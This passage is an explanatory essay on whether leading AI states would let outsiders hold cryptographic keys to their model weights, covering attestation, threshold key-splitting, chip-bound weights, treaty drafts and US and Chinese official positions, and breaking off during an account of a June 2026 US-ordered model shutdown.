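# Why leading AI states might refuse to let outsiders hold keys to their models

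## What it means for an outsider to hold a key to an AI model

Key custody is a proposed way of controlling the most capable AI models. A model's owner keeps it encrypted on its own computers, while other parties hold the key, or shares of the key, needed to run it there. Some proposals would give keys to outside key holders, meaning foreign governments or an international body. A treaty-limited model is one whose use or further training would be restricted by an international agreement.

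The idea mainly concerns the United States and China, which in late 2026 are the leading AI states, meaning those whose developers build frontier models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The two countries' lead rests on computing power, along with talent, data and ownership of the models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a plan for middle-sized economies to pool their efforts, projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the plan put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. An agreement that either country stayed out of would therefore miss much of what it was meant to control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements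 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly treats verification as a problem between the United States and China.

Leading AI states have obvious reasons not to let outsiders hold keys to their models. A foreign key holder might shut a model off, learn secrets from how its owner uses it, or take away military options. How much each reason matters depends on what the key does.

### Why control the key and not the file

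Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), training produces hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The weights are also a file, so a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place, then make more copies that work just as well. Nobody can remotely delete a copy from a disconnected machine in another country. Companies already have this problem with their own customers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that once weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. Two rival governments would be no better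 able to enforce an agreement with each other.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for encrypted model weights. The format is meant to make it computationally infeasible for someone without the keys to use the model or recover anything meaningful from it, even if they have the entire file and can copy and analyze it with any available tool. The file can then be distributed, and only the key needs guarding. The design assumes that a trustworthy service manages the keys and doesn't cover how to protect that service, but most of the dispute between states is about who runs it.

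A treaty would also have to prevent the state whose developers trained the model from keeping an unlocked copy. When a developer sells access to a locked model, keeping such a copy is not a problem, because the lock is meant to restrain the customer. Under key custody, the lock is meant to restrain the state itself, and its developers had the unencrypted weights before anyone locked them. If they kept even one unencrypted copy, the outsiders' keys would be worthless. The weights therefore have to be encrypted as soon as they are created. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware for this called flexHEG, which puts a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip. An extra processor inside the enclosure could require weights to be encrypted before they left the device, possibly so that only specific other devices could decrypt them.

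### How the lock works

The nearest thing in use today is a commercial product from NVIDIA, the American company that designs many of the chips AI models run on. Its guide, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, covers "confidential computing", which keeps data and programs protected even while a machine is working on them. The guide addresses a customer and a model developer who do not fully trust each other. The customer wants to run the model on its own premises so that its data stays there, while the developer, according to NVIDIA, wants to keep exclusive control of the weights.

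According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a chapter of that guide, the developer encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software that will run them, and writes down the conditions for releasing the key. The customer then starts that software inside a trusted execution environment, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a hardware-enforced isolation boundary. The processor encrypts the memory inside the boundary with keys that the machine's own operating system never holds, so even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only encrypted data.

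The next step is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of which hardware and software are running. The verifier sends a random number for one-time use, and the machine ties its report to that number so that nobody can pass the check by replaying an old report. The verifier then compares the report with a list of approved values. If everything matches, a key service confirms who is asking and sends the key over a secure channel into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights and the model begins to answer requests.

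If anything does not match, the key service does not release the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed" in this way and to log every attestation and key release without recording prompts, responses or the weights. Key custody between states would leave this sequence almost unchanged. The main difference is that a foreign government or an international body, instead of the developer's key service, would decide whether to release the key.

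The signature on the report is believable because it depends on a secret key inside the chip. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. A verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signature back to NVIDIA, and so has to trust NVIDIA. A bank can accept this, but a Chinese ministry may not want to take an American company's word for what a chip is running.

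The same private keys can tie a model to particular chips. In public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message with the public half of a key pair, but only the private half unlocks it. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification methods includes one in which a model's owner encrypts its weights with the public keys of the chips that will later run them, so that only those chips can decrypt them. Scher and Thiergart find this attractive because inspectors who know which chips can run a model need only locate those chips to know everywhere it is used. The private keys stay on the chips, so no foreigner holds one. Giving an outsider a key would add a second lock, and a government could consistently accept the binding to chips while rejecting the foreign key.

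Even when the hardware is sound, attestation only identifies the software, and someone still has to judge whether that software is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes an approved program that contains a function for exporting the weights. The program would pass attestation and receive the key with that function still in place. Outsiders with a key could withhold a model from its owner, but they could not run it on the owner's machines against the owner's wishes. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that whoever operates the machines can refuse to start a job or can stop one that is running.

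### What is on sale and what nobody has built

Companies now routinely release keys on the strength of an attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI among those using this practice to protect proprietary weights on corporate premises. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that lets a developer attach signed release conditions to a set of weights. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration is much weaker because it runs in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic without using real chips.

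No existing hardware can withstand a state that possesses the chip. An attacker who extracts the chip's key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's own. According to Nertney, the H100's protections were not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks." In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that researchers disclosed practical physical attacks on such protections in 2025. Sakurai judges robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026 and concludes that safety depends for now on who guards the machine. That is tolerable when a reputable cloud company guards it, but under a treaty the guard would be the state that the protections are supposed to constrain.

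Writers on treaties knew of this gap before the 2025 attacks. Scher and Thiergart thought chip-bound weights were unlikely to survive physical attack without substantial hardening, and the whole flexHEG proposal depends on resistance to state-level tampering. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that commercial designs are a poor starting point because their makers plan for weaker attackers and rush new chips to market, and buyers have trouble judging how secure the chips are.

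Catching compromised devices during production is difficult. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest exhaustively testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slips n bad devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At that sampling rate, the chance is 63% for a thousand bad devices but only 0.1% for one, and a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model. The plan also puts cameras and resident foreign staff in the factories and distributes finished devices among customers at random. But a state can still tamper with a chip after delivery, when the factory checks are over.

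The proposed remedies exist only as designs. Rival blocs could develop the secure parts together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could supply its own security processor, with one bloc's tamper-proof casing inside the other's, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Until someone builds one of these designs, the weakness gives a leading AI state a separate reason to refuse, because a state that kept the bargain would hand over control in return for protection that its rival might be able to break.

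### Splitting the key

States are unlikely to give a whole key to one foreigner, so proposals tend to spread control among several parties. The standard tool is a threshold scheme, which splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can open the lock but fewer cannot. For example, if the owner state, two other governments and two international bodies each hold one share in a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of them can open the lock together.

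The usual construction is geometric. Let the key be the number 7, and hide it as the height at which the curve y = 7 + 2x + x² crosses the vertical axis. Each party receives one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three parties can redraw it and read off the 7. Two points fit endless such curves, each crossing the axis at a different height. (With ordinary whole numbers two points still give something away; the first two parties here could work out that the key is odd. Real schemes calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, and then two points reveal nothing.)

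The number of parties able to open the lock also determines how many can block it, which gives rise to the fear of a shut-off. Anyone who assembles the complete key can keep it, so the shares would have to be combined only inside the attested chip.

Two parties can also divide the model instead of the key. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which one party holds some of the weights and the other holds the rest, so both must take part in every computation. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away.

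### What the key is needed for

How much power an outsider gains by holding a key depends on the kind of key. With a per-use key, the outsider must supply the key, or keep renewing it, for as long as the model runs, so withholding it stops a working system. The owner needs a start-up key only to load the model, which then runs until something forces a restart. A recovery key stays in a vault in case the owner loses its own, and it gives the outsider no say in ordinary use.

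NVIDIA's sequence is of the start-up sort: the key goes in at launch. The Weight Custody Manifest comes closer to a per-use key. Its specification, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes it, makes the protected software renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if the authorisation lapses the software has to stop serving and wipe the key. (Whether the key has really gone from the machine's memory is a separate question, which a change of status in the software cannot settle.)

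The objections apply more strongly to some of these arrangements than to others. A government that fears being cut off in a crisis has most to fear from a per-use key, and less from a start-up key as long as its machines stay on. A recovery key cannot switch anything off, but it raises concerns about espionage because it can open a stolen copy of the encrypted file.

### What can count as evidence

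The clearest published scheme of this kind is *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research institute Forethought. It sketches a joint venture to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The venture would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them to each founding member state. Its data centres would have kill switches, which let someone other than the user stop a system from working, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half the data centres. No government has endorsed the proposal.

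Nobody appears to have formally offered a key regime to Washington, Beijing or any other government, though a private approach could have gone unreported. No refusal is on record, so any forecast of one is an inference.

Official statements are the most direct evidence of whether a government would let outsiders hold keys to its models. But they are easy to make, and a government that expects to bargain has reason to sound more rigid than it is. Stronger evidence comes from what states did in comparable cases, where their choices had larger consequences for them, such as when someone else could disable equipment they relied on or when inspectors asked to enter their nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, a fighter jet or a uranium plant differs from an AI model in ways that could matter. Analysts can also study the structure of the arrangement without any government's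 help. If the holders of the key shares can together keep a model locked, they can do so whatever they promised when they signed, and a cautious defence ministry will plan for that. This analysis can't show what a government would want in return for accepting the risk.

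## The main positions and who holds them

Officials in Washington and Beijing have said a good deal about international control of AI in general, and researchers have drafted treaties to restrain it, but hardly any of this mentions keys. It supports four positions:

- **Refusal**: no foreign or international body gets a say over a state's own frontier models.
- **Exemption**: other states accept controls, while the leading AI states keep their own keys.
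- **Equal custody**: the leading states must give up sole control first, because the most dangerous models are theirs.
- **Limits without outside keys**: every state keeps sole control of its models but accepts inspection, reporting or a cap on what it builds.

### Refusal

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the American case to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 and to a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Across the two speeches, Kratsios argued that:

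1. AI will shape economic growth, national security and competition between countries, so the United States must lead in it.
2. International bodies would run AI through bureaucracy and central control, which stifles innovation and makes it likelier that someone will use the technology for tyranny.
3. Different peoples have different needs, so the governance of AI must be local.
4. The United States therefore rejects control of AI by international bodies.

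Sources differ on the exact wording of the last point. In the machine-made transcript from the United Nations, Kratsios rejects efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI", while Axios (2025) quoted the phrase as "centralized control and global governance". If the transcript is right, Kratsios might have been leaving room for some looser kind of global governance. Kratsios (2026) ruled that out in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

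Others in the administration have said much the same. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported.

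Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which means regulation from abroad. The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust" instead, which could include rules made in Washington. In Hürriyet Daily News' fuller quotation, Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which is broad enough to cover a key held by outsiders.

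None of these statements mentions keys to model weights. They support refusing outside keys only if holding a key is a form of control. That assumption is easy to accept when the key holder is an international body, because a government can ignore a regulator's ruling but cannot run an encrypted model without the key. A government that won't accept the regulator therefore has even more reason to turn down the key holder.

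The inference is weaker for a bargain between two governments. Kratsios told the Security Council that progress would come partly from the cooperation of statesmen, and Helberg was open to closer work with other countries on particular threats. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If Washington and Beijing each held a share of the other's keys, no supranational body would be involved. Each country's main rival would have a hold over it, which a defence ministry may consider worse, but the statements against global governance don't address that case.

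The way the United States sells AI abroad also offers some indirect evidence. Kratsios promised the New Delhi audience that American companies could build them AI infrastructure with little risk of a backdoor, and added, "They build it; it's yours." The offer only makes sense if buyers worry about foreign access to their systems. Since the US government understands this worry so well in its customers, it probably shares it.

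Chinese officials start from different premises. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI brings serious risks and must always remain under human control.
2. Every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or wealth, and others must respect its sovereignty.
3. No country or company can manage the risks alone, so the rules should rest on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel.

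Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry, relayed the demand for human control from a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026 (*Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, 2026). The equal right to development comes from *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, made the third point when asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

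This isn't a refusal, and on paper a UN body with a share of every country's keys would fit both the demand for human control and the preference for the UN. The obstacle is sovereignty, a word Chinese officials have used in several ways. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. In August 2026, when a reporter asked about an American plan to stop partner countries from joining competing AI initiatives, the spokesperson Lin Jian called for respect for "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Sun paired sovereignty with cultural diversity and said that AI should not reflect only one country's culture.

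Each complaint is about foreign technology or foreign pressure reaching into a country. None of the three officials discussed foreign control over China's own models. But a government that objects when Washington tells other countries which groups to join would presumably object much more if Washington could lock a Chinese model.

"Human control" is even less informative. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the phrase again with Trump in September, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he made the same demand at the November talks. Ma had used it at the Security Council in 2025, along with a warning about weapons that kill without human intervention. The phrase calls for control by people rather than machines but doesn't specify which people, so an inspector in Geneva with a key share would satisfy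 it as well as a general in Beijing.

A forecast of refusal is better supported for the United States than for China, because Washington has rejected the sort of institution that might hold keys. Beijing has endorsed that sort of institution, so predicting its refusal requires assuming that it would withdraw its support once the institution could switch off Chinese models.

### Exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) spares five nuclear-armed states the inspections it requires of everyone else. Several writers on AI have taken it as a model. Applied to AI, the argument is:

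1. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which a few companies in a few countries make.
2. Countries that regulate their own developers will not want laxer countries to undercut them.
3. The chip-making countries should therefore sell advanced chips in quantity only to states that accept international safeguards.
4. The leading AI states, whom nobody is in a position to compel, keep their own models and their own keys.

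Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has argued for the first three steps, and the fourth comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safeguards and check that states complied, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield based the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which similarly restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment.

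The agreement would grow out of the American export controls of October 2022 in four phases:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies.
- Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check the record at random.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips.
- Members withhold chips from any state that stays outside the agency.

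Belfield expected the threat to work because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state cannot become independent by stockpiling them. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The burden on everyone else would be small, since the chips in question are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

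The proposal is about chips and would not give outsiders a key to another state's weights, but two of its security features come close. With "remote enforcement", a chip needs a regularly renewed certificate from another party and slows down or stops without it. With "multiparty control", the chips for a training run start only after every party has approved the job cryptographically, which Belfield compared to "distributing a veto". Either feature would give an outsider much the same power as a per-use key, but over the chips rather than the weights. Belfield wanted these features mainly to guard against smuggling, because a diverted chip is no use to a thief who can't get the approval.

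A third feature, location checking, shows how such a defence might work without any power to switch things off. A verifier sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip 3,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims must answer at least 20 milliseconds late. (Belfield gave the delay for a chip moved from Europe to China as a few microseconds, which is far too small.)

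Belfield's agreement would require all members, including the United States, to follow the agency's safeguards and track their own chips, with no exemption for the leading states. Members would still have unequal power to cut others off, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and those five would decide who else could buy. Belfield thought the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fear of Chinese espionage. The NPT, by contrast, gave the same privilege to both sides of the Cold War. A version of Belfield's agreement that exempted both leading AI states would have to offer China what the chip controls are meant to deny it.

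Belfield expected the agreement to face the same complaint as the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not. Belfield replied that export controls already affect the whole market and shut China out, while the agreement would at least offer a way back in. American policy has since shifted further towards exclusion. In November 2026, according to Business Standard, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers.

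Other proposals exempt certain activities. In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed certifying countries for their oversight of "civilian AI", a plan that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes in its review of the field. Leaving out military AI would most benefit the states that have the most of it, so it could in effect exempt the leading states without naming them.

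States outside the privileged group have already objected to such arrangements. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail. China objected a day later, when Ma said that AI governance could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". China's objection is more awkward for an exemption for the two leading states, because Beijing would gain from the exemption but would have to defend it to the developing countries whose case it has been making.

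### Equal custody

The case for binding the leading states first comes mostly from people who think that advanced AI could kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group behind *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes it in this form:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, and nobody knows how to make it safe.
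2. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China.
3. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.
4. Both countries must therefore stop together, and each must be able to check on the other without trusting it.

Equal custody adds that each country should give outsiders part of the key to its most capable models. This proposal doesn't follow automatically from the other steps, and the treaty drafts mostly rely on different tools.

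Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so neither country could train such a model again. Both would also have to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, reveal where their AI chips are and let others monitor how they use them. In return, they would run the agreement together as the first members of its executive council.

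MIRI's overview of the agreement lists chip controls, research restrictions and enforcement, but no key for outsiders. This is probably because a training cap takes effect before there is a dangerous model to lock. People could keep using today's AI. A key would matter if somebody had already trained a model that both governments considered too dangerous to leave in one country's hands. So someone could support MIRI's agreement without having an opinion on who should hold the keys.

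MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that verification might leak sensitive information, but argues that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. It also accepts that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

A second, more demanding draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer's government would submit the code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training, including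 the finished version, and order a pause if the model looked worrying.

Unlike a key, a usable copy lets an outsider run the model. The demand for copies applies only to models that the treaty permits, which would be well behind the frontier, and the agency would have to keep what it learned secret unless it found a violation. Even so, a government that feared outside keys would be unlikely to find this draft more comfortable.

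The draft also gives the leading states little protection against being outvoted. The agency's council would have 15 members, with reserved seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over the objections of all five. In an emergency, the agency's director could lower the training limits immediately, for up to thirty days, before the council voted on the change.

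Writers in this field also speak of an "off switch", usually meaning the laws, monitoring and chip controls that a government would need to halt AI development in its own country. The term is easy to confuse with the kill switch that governments fear. The notes to the book's draft mention a modest version, in which states keep the option of shutting down research later without doing so now, but recommend against waiting. Each government would still decide for itself when to stop, whereas under key custody an outsider could make that decision for it.

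Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Developers could exceed an agreed amount of computing power only if their models, information security and management were audited. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. American and Chinese companies would thus be subject to orders from a network that included foreigners. The orders would be legally binding, but a developer that disobeyed would still have its weights and keys.

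One practical problem is that the institutes Scholefield and colleagues list for early 2025 include an American one but none in China, though Belfield noted in 2024 that China had committed to setting one up. Another is that testing is still too immature to certify a model as safe, as the British institute has acknowledged, so the network could stop a leading state's most valuable project on evidence that experts might reasonably dispute.

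Researchers also disagree on how much computation should trigger controls. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a shared international laboratory may build models. Tolga Bilge's treaty sets that higher threshold at 10^23 operations and bans everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve models above 10^24 operations for a multinational consortium.

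These laboratories come closer to equal custody than any training cap does, because the United States and China would no longer own the most capable new models. Forethought's joint venture comes closest to shared keys, though it is hardly equal because the American side would hold a majority of the votes.

Smaller countries have a clear interest in binding the leading states. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world needed a framework to contain the harm from a few countries and companies holding immense power. Panama's foreign minister called for international rules and independent audits of AI systems, but neither minister asked for a key to the models.

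### Limits without outside keys

Most of the machinery in these treaty drafts would work if every state kept its keys. The case for stopping there is:

1. A state that accepts a limit mainly needs to know that its rivals are keeping to the same limit.
2. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and large buildings, all of which are hard to hide.
3. Inspectors can check these things without seeing the weights or holding a key.
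4. States can therefore restrain each other through caps, reports and inspections while each keeps sole control of its models.

According to Belfield, if 2024 trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. MIRI would look for such sites using supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and Thiergart's method of binding a model to particular chips also does not require outsiders to hold a key.

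Belfield describes a method by which an auditor could detect undeclared training runs without learning what the chips are computing. The operator of a data centre declares which chips are busy. The auditor then picks chips at random and sends each a cryptographic challenge with a deadline. An idle chip can answer in time, but one that is training a model may not, so late answers from chips declared idle point to an undeclared run. Belfield also suggests that inspectors could visit, but look only at randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

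This approach has an advantage over key custody because it can survive some cheating. A single compromised chip may be enough to defeat key custody, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. But a secret training run needs many chips. If a state diverts ten thousand chips and inspectors sample one in a thousand, the inspectors have a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one diverted chip, provided the diverted chips are in the pool they sample from.

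Inspectors can find a forbidden run but can't stop it, so the other states have to respond. MIRI lists sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project as possible responses. A key holder, by contrast, could decline to unlock the model. Whether that difference justifies the extra intrusion depends on how much warning a breach would give. Detection may be enough if a forbidden model takes months to become dangerous, but the response would come too late if the model could do its damage in days.

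Limits on training have two other weaknesses. They don't cover models that already exist, which need far fewer chips to run than they took to train. They also become less effective as methods improve, because developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think officials should revise the thresholds as often as every couple of months. That schedule would be hard for two rival governments to keep.

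The history of arms control offers some encouragement, but it also shows how slowly states accept inspection. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site visits held up agreements during the Cold War. When the two sides finally made deals in the early 1970s, each checked on the other with its own satellites, seismographs and spies, which required no cooperation. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had no model agreement for NPT inspections until the early 1970s. Industry can resist too. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies would have a similar complaint.

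Recent official statements come closer to this position than to any other form of control, but do not reach it. Helberg said the administration was talking with allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats. According to Stan's report of the Chinese account, Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Guo said governments must quickly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants the leading countries to share information about new safety risks. A government could do all of this without letting inspectors into a data centre.

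The American government has also disputed the reason for having limits. Kratsios told the Security Council that fixation on "so-called existential risk" was a danger to progress, nearly the opposite of MIRI's starting point. Trump was more guarded in Shenzhen, saying that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. But at the UN two months earlier, he had proposed monitoring AI through the Department of Justice, without foreign participation.

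### Where the positions part

Supporters of refusal and supporters of equal custody largely agree that an outside key would work as a kill switch. Those who favor refusal see this as a danger, while those who favor equal custody want it, because a key that could never stop a model would not restrain its owner. Evidence that outsiders could not really switch a model off would therefore reassure the first group and disappoint the second. It would also help those who prefer limits without outside keys argue that custody creates suspicion without adding safety.

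They disagree more about secrets. A key holder might learn when a state runs a model, on what machines and how often, even without seeing any prompts. MIRI concedes that inspectors would learn things too. A state choosing between letting outsiders hold keys and admitting inspectors therefore has to compare what each would reveal, and the espionage argument against keys may also apply to inspectors.

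The military disadvantage of an agreement depends on which models it covers. Kratsios told the Security Council that AI would have "revolutionary applications for war and for peace" and would help soldiers decide faster. If the armed forces rely on a treaty-limited model, an outside key holder gains some influence over their operations. A training cap would instead deny them a better model they might have had later. An agreement limited to civilian AI would avoid both problems, but only if the parties could tell civilian models from military ones even though the same weights can serve both purposes.

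Exemption depends on whether the NPT's bargain transfers to AI at all. Supporters of exemption need a way to decide which states count as leaders, and a reason for other states to accept the decision. The NPT recognized as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before a set date. The closest equivalent Belfield offers for AI is control of chips, which would put the Netherlands in the privileged group and leave China out.

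## Would an outside key work as a kill switch?

Whether outsiders could shut off a model depends first on how many shares of the key they hold. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n holders can open the lock, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing, because only k − 1 shares remain. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, three holders are enough either to open the lock or to keep it shut.

If the owner holds only one of those five shares, three outsiders could open the model without the owner's consent, and they could collude to open a stolen copy. To prevent this, k must be larger than the number of outsiders. An owner with one share can achieve that only by requiring every share, so that k = n. Then n − k + 1 is 1, and any single outsider can keep the model locked.

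The owner can do better by holding several shares. Suppose it has w of them, m outsiders have one each, and the threshold is k = m + 1. The outsiders have only m shares between them, so they can never open the model alone. If r of them refuse, the owner and the remaining outsiders still have w + m − r shares, which reaches m + 1 as long as r is smaller than w. Blocking the model therefore takes w outsiders acting together, provided w is no greater than m. With four outsiders, the options include:

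| Owner's shares (w) | Scheme | Outsiders who must agree | Outsiders who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-of-5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5-of-6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5-of-8 | 1 | 4 |

The last two columns always add up to five. Each extra share the owner holds makes a shut-off harder, but it also means the owner needs one fewer outsider to agree. An owner with five shares could open the model alone and nobody could shut it off, but the outsiders would no longer control anything.

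Governments would also care who the outsiders were. With four shares, the United States would need only one willing partner to run its model. If Britain were among the key holders, Washington could feel fairly safe, but Beijing would conclude that the lock hardly constrained the Americans. If Beijing chose the key holders, Washington would want more shares. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate the choice of key holders and the number of shares together.

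Key holders can also fail by accident, for example when a server room floods or nobody answers the phone. Suppose each of five holders is independently unavailable 5% of the time. All five would be available 77% of the time (0.95^5), so a 5-of-5 scheme would leave the model locked almost a quarter of the time. A 3-of-5 scheme would work 99.9% of the time. Giving the owner extra shares also makes the scheme more reliable. If the owner is always available and only the four outsiders can fail, the arrangements in the table would work about 81%, 98.6% and 99.999% of the time.

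These figures greatly understate the risk in a political crisis because they assume that each outsider fails independently, which is reasonable for floods but not for wars. Governments in the same alliance tend to refuse together, and a powerful country can put pressure on several key holders at once. Suppose that 1% of the time some crisis leads all four outsiders to refuse. An owner with four shares is then locked out at least 1% of the time, about 1,600 times as often as the figure based on independence implies. That 1% would also probably include the days when the owner most wanted to use its model.

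The arithmetic shows who could lock a model, but evidence on whether they would has to come from other ways of cutting off people's access.

### The American shutdown of June 2026

The nearest case is an order from the American government to an American company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

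Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

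Customers had no notice, though Anthropic may have had a little. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum and of an earlier request that Anthropic withdraw the models voluntarily. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

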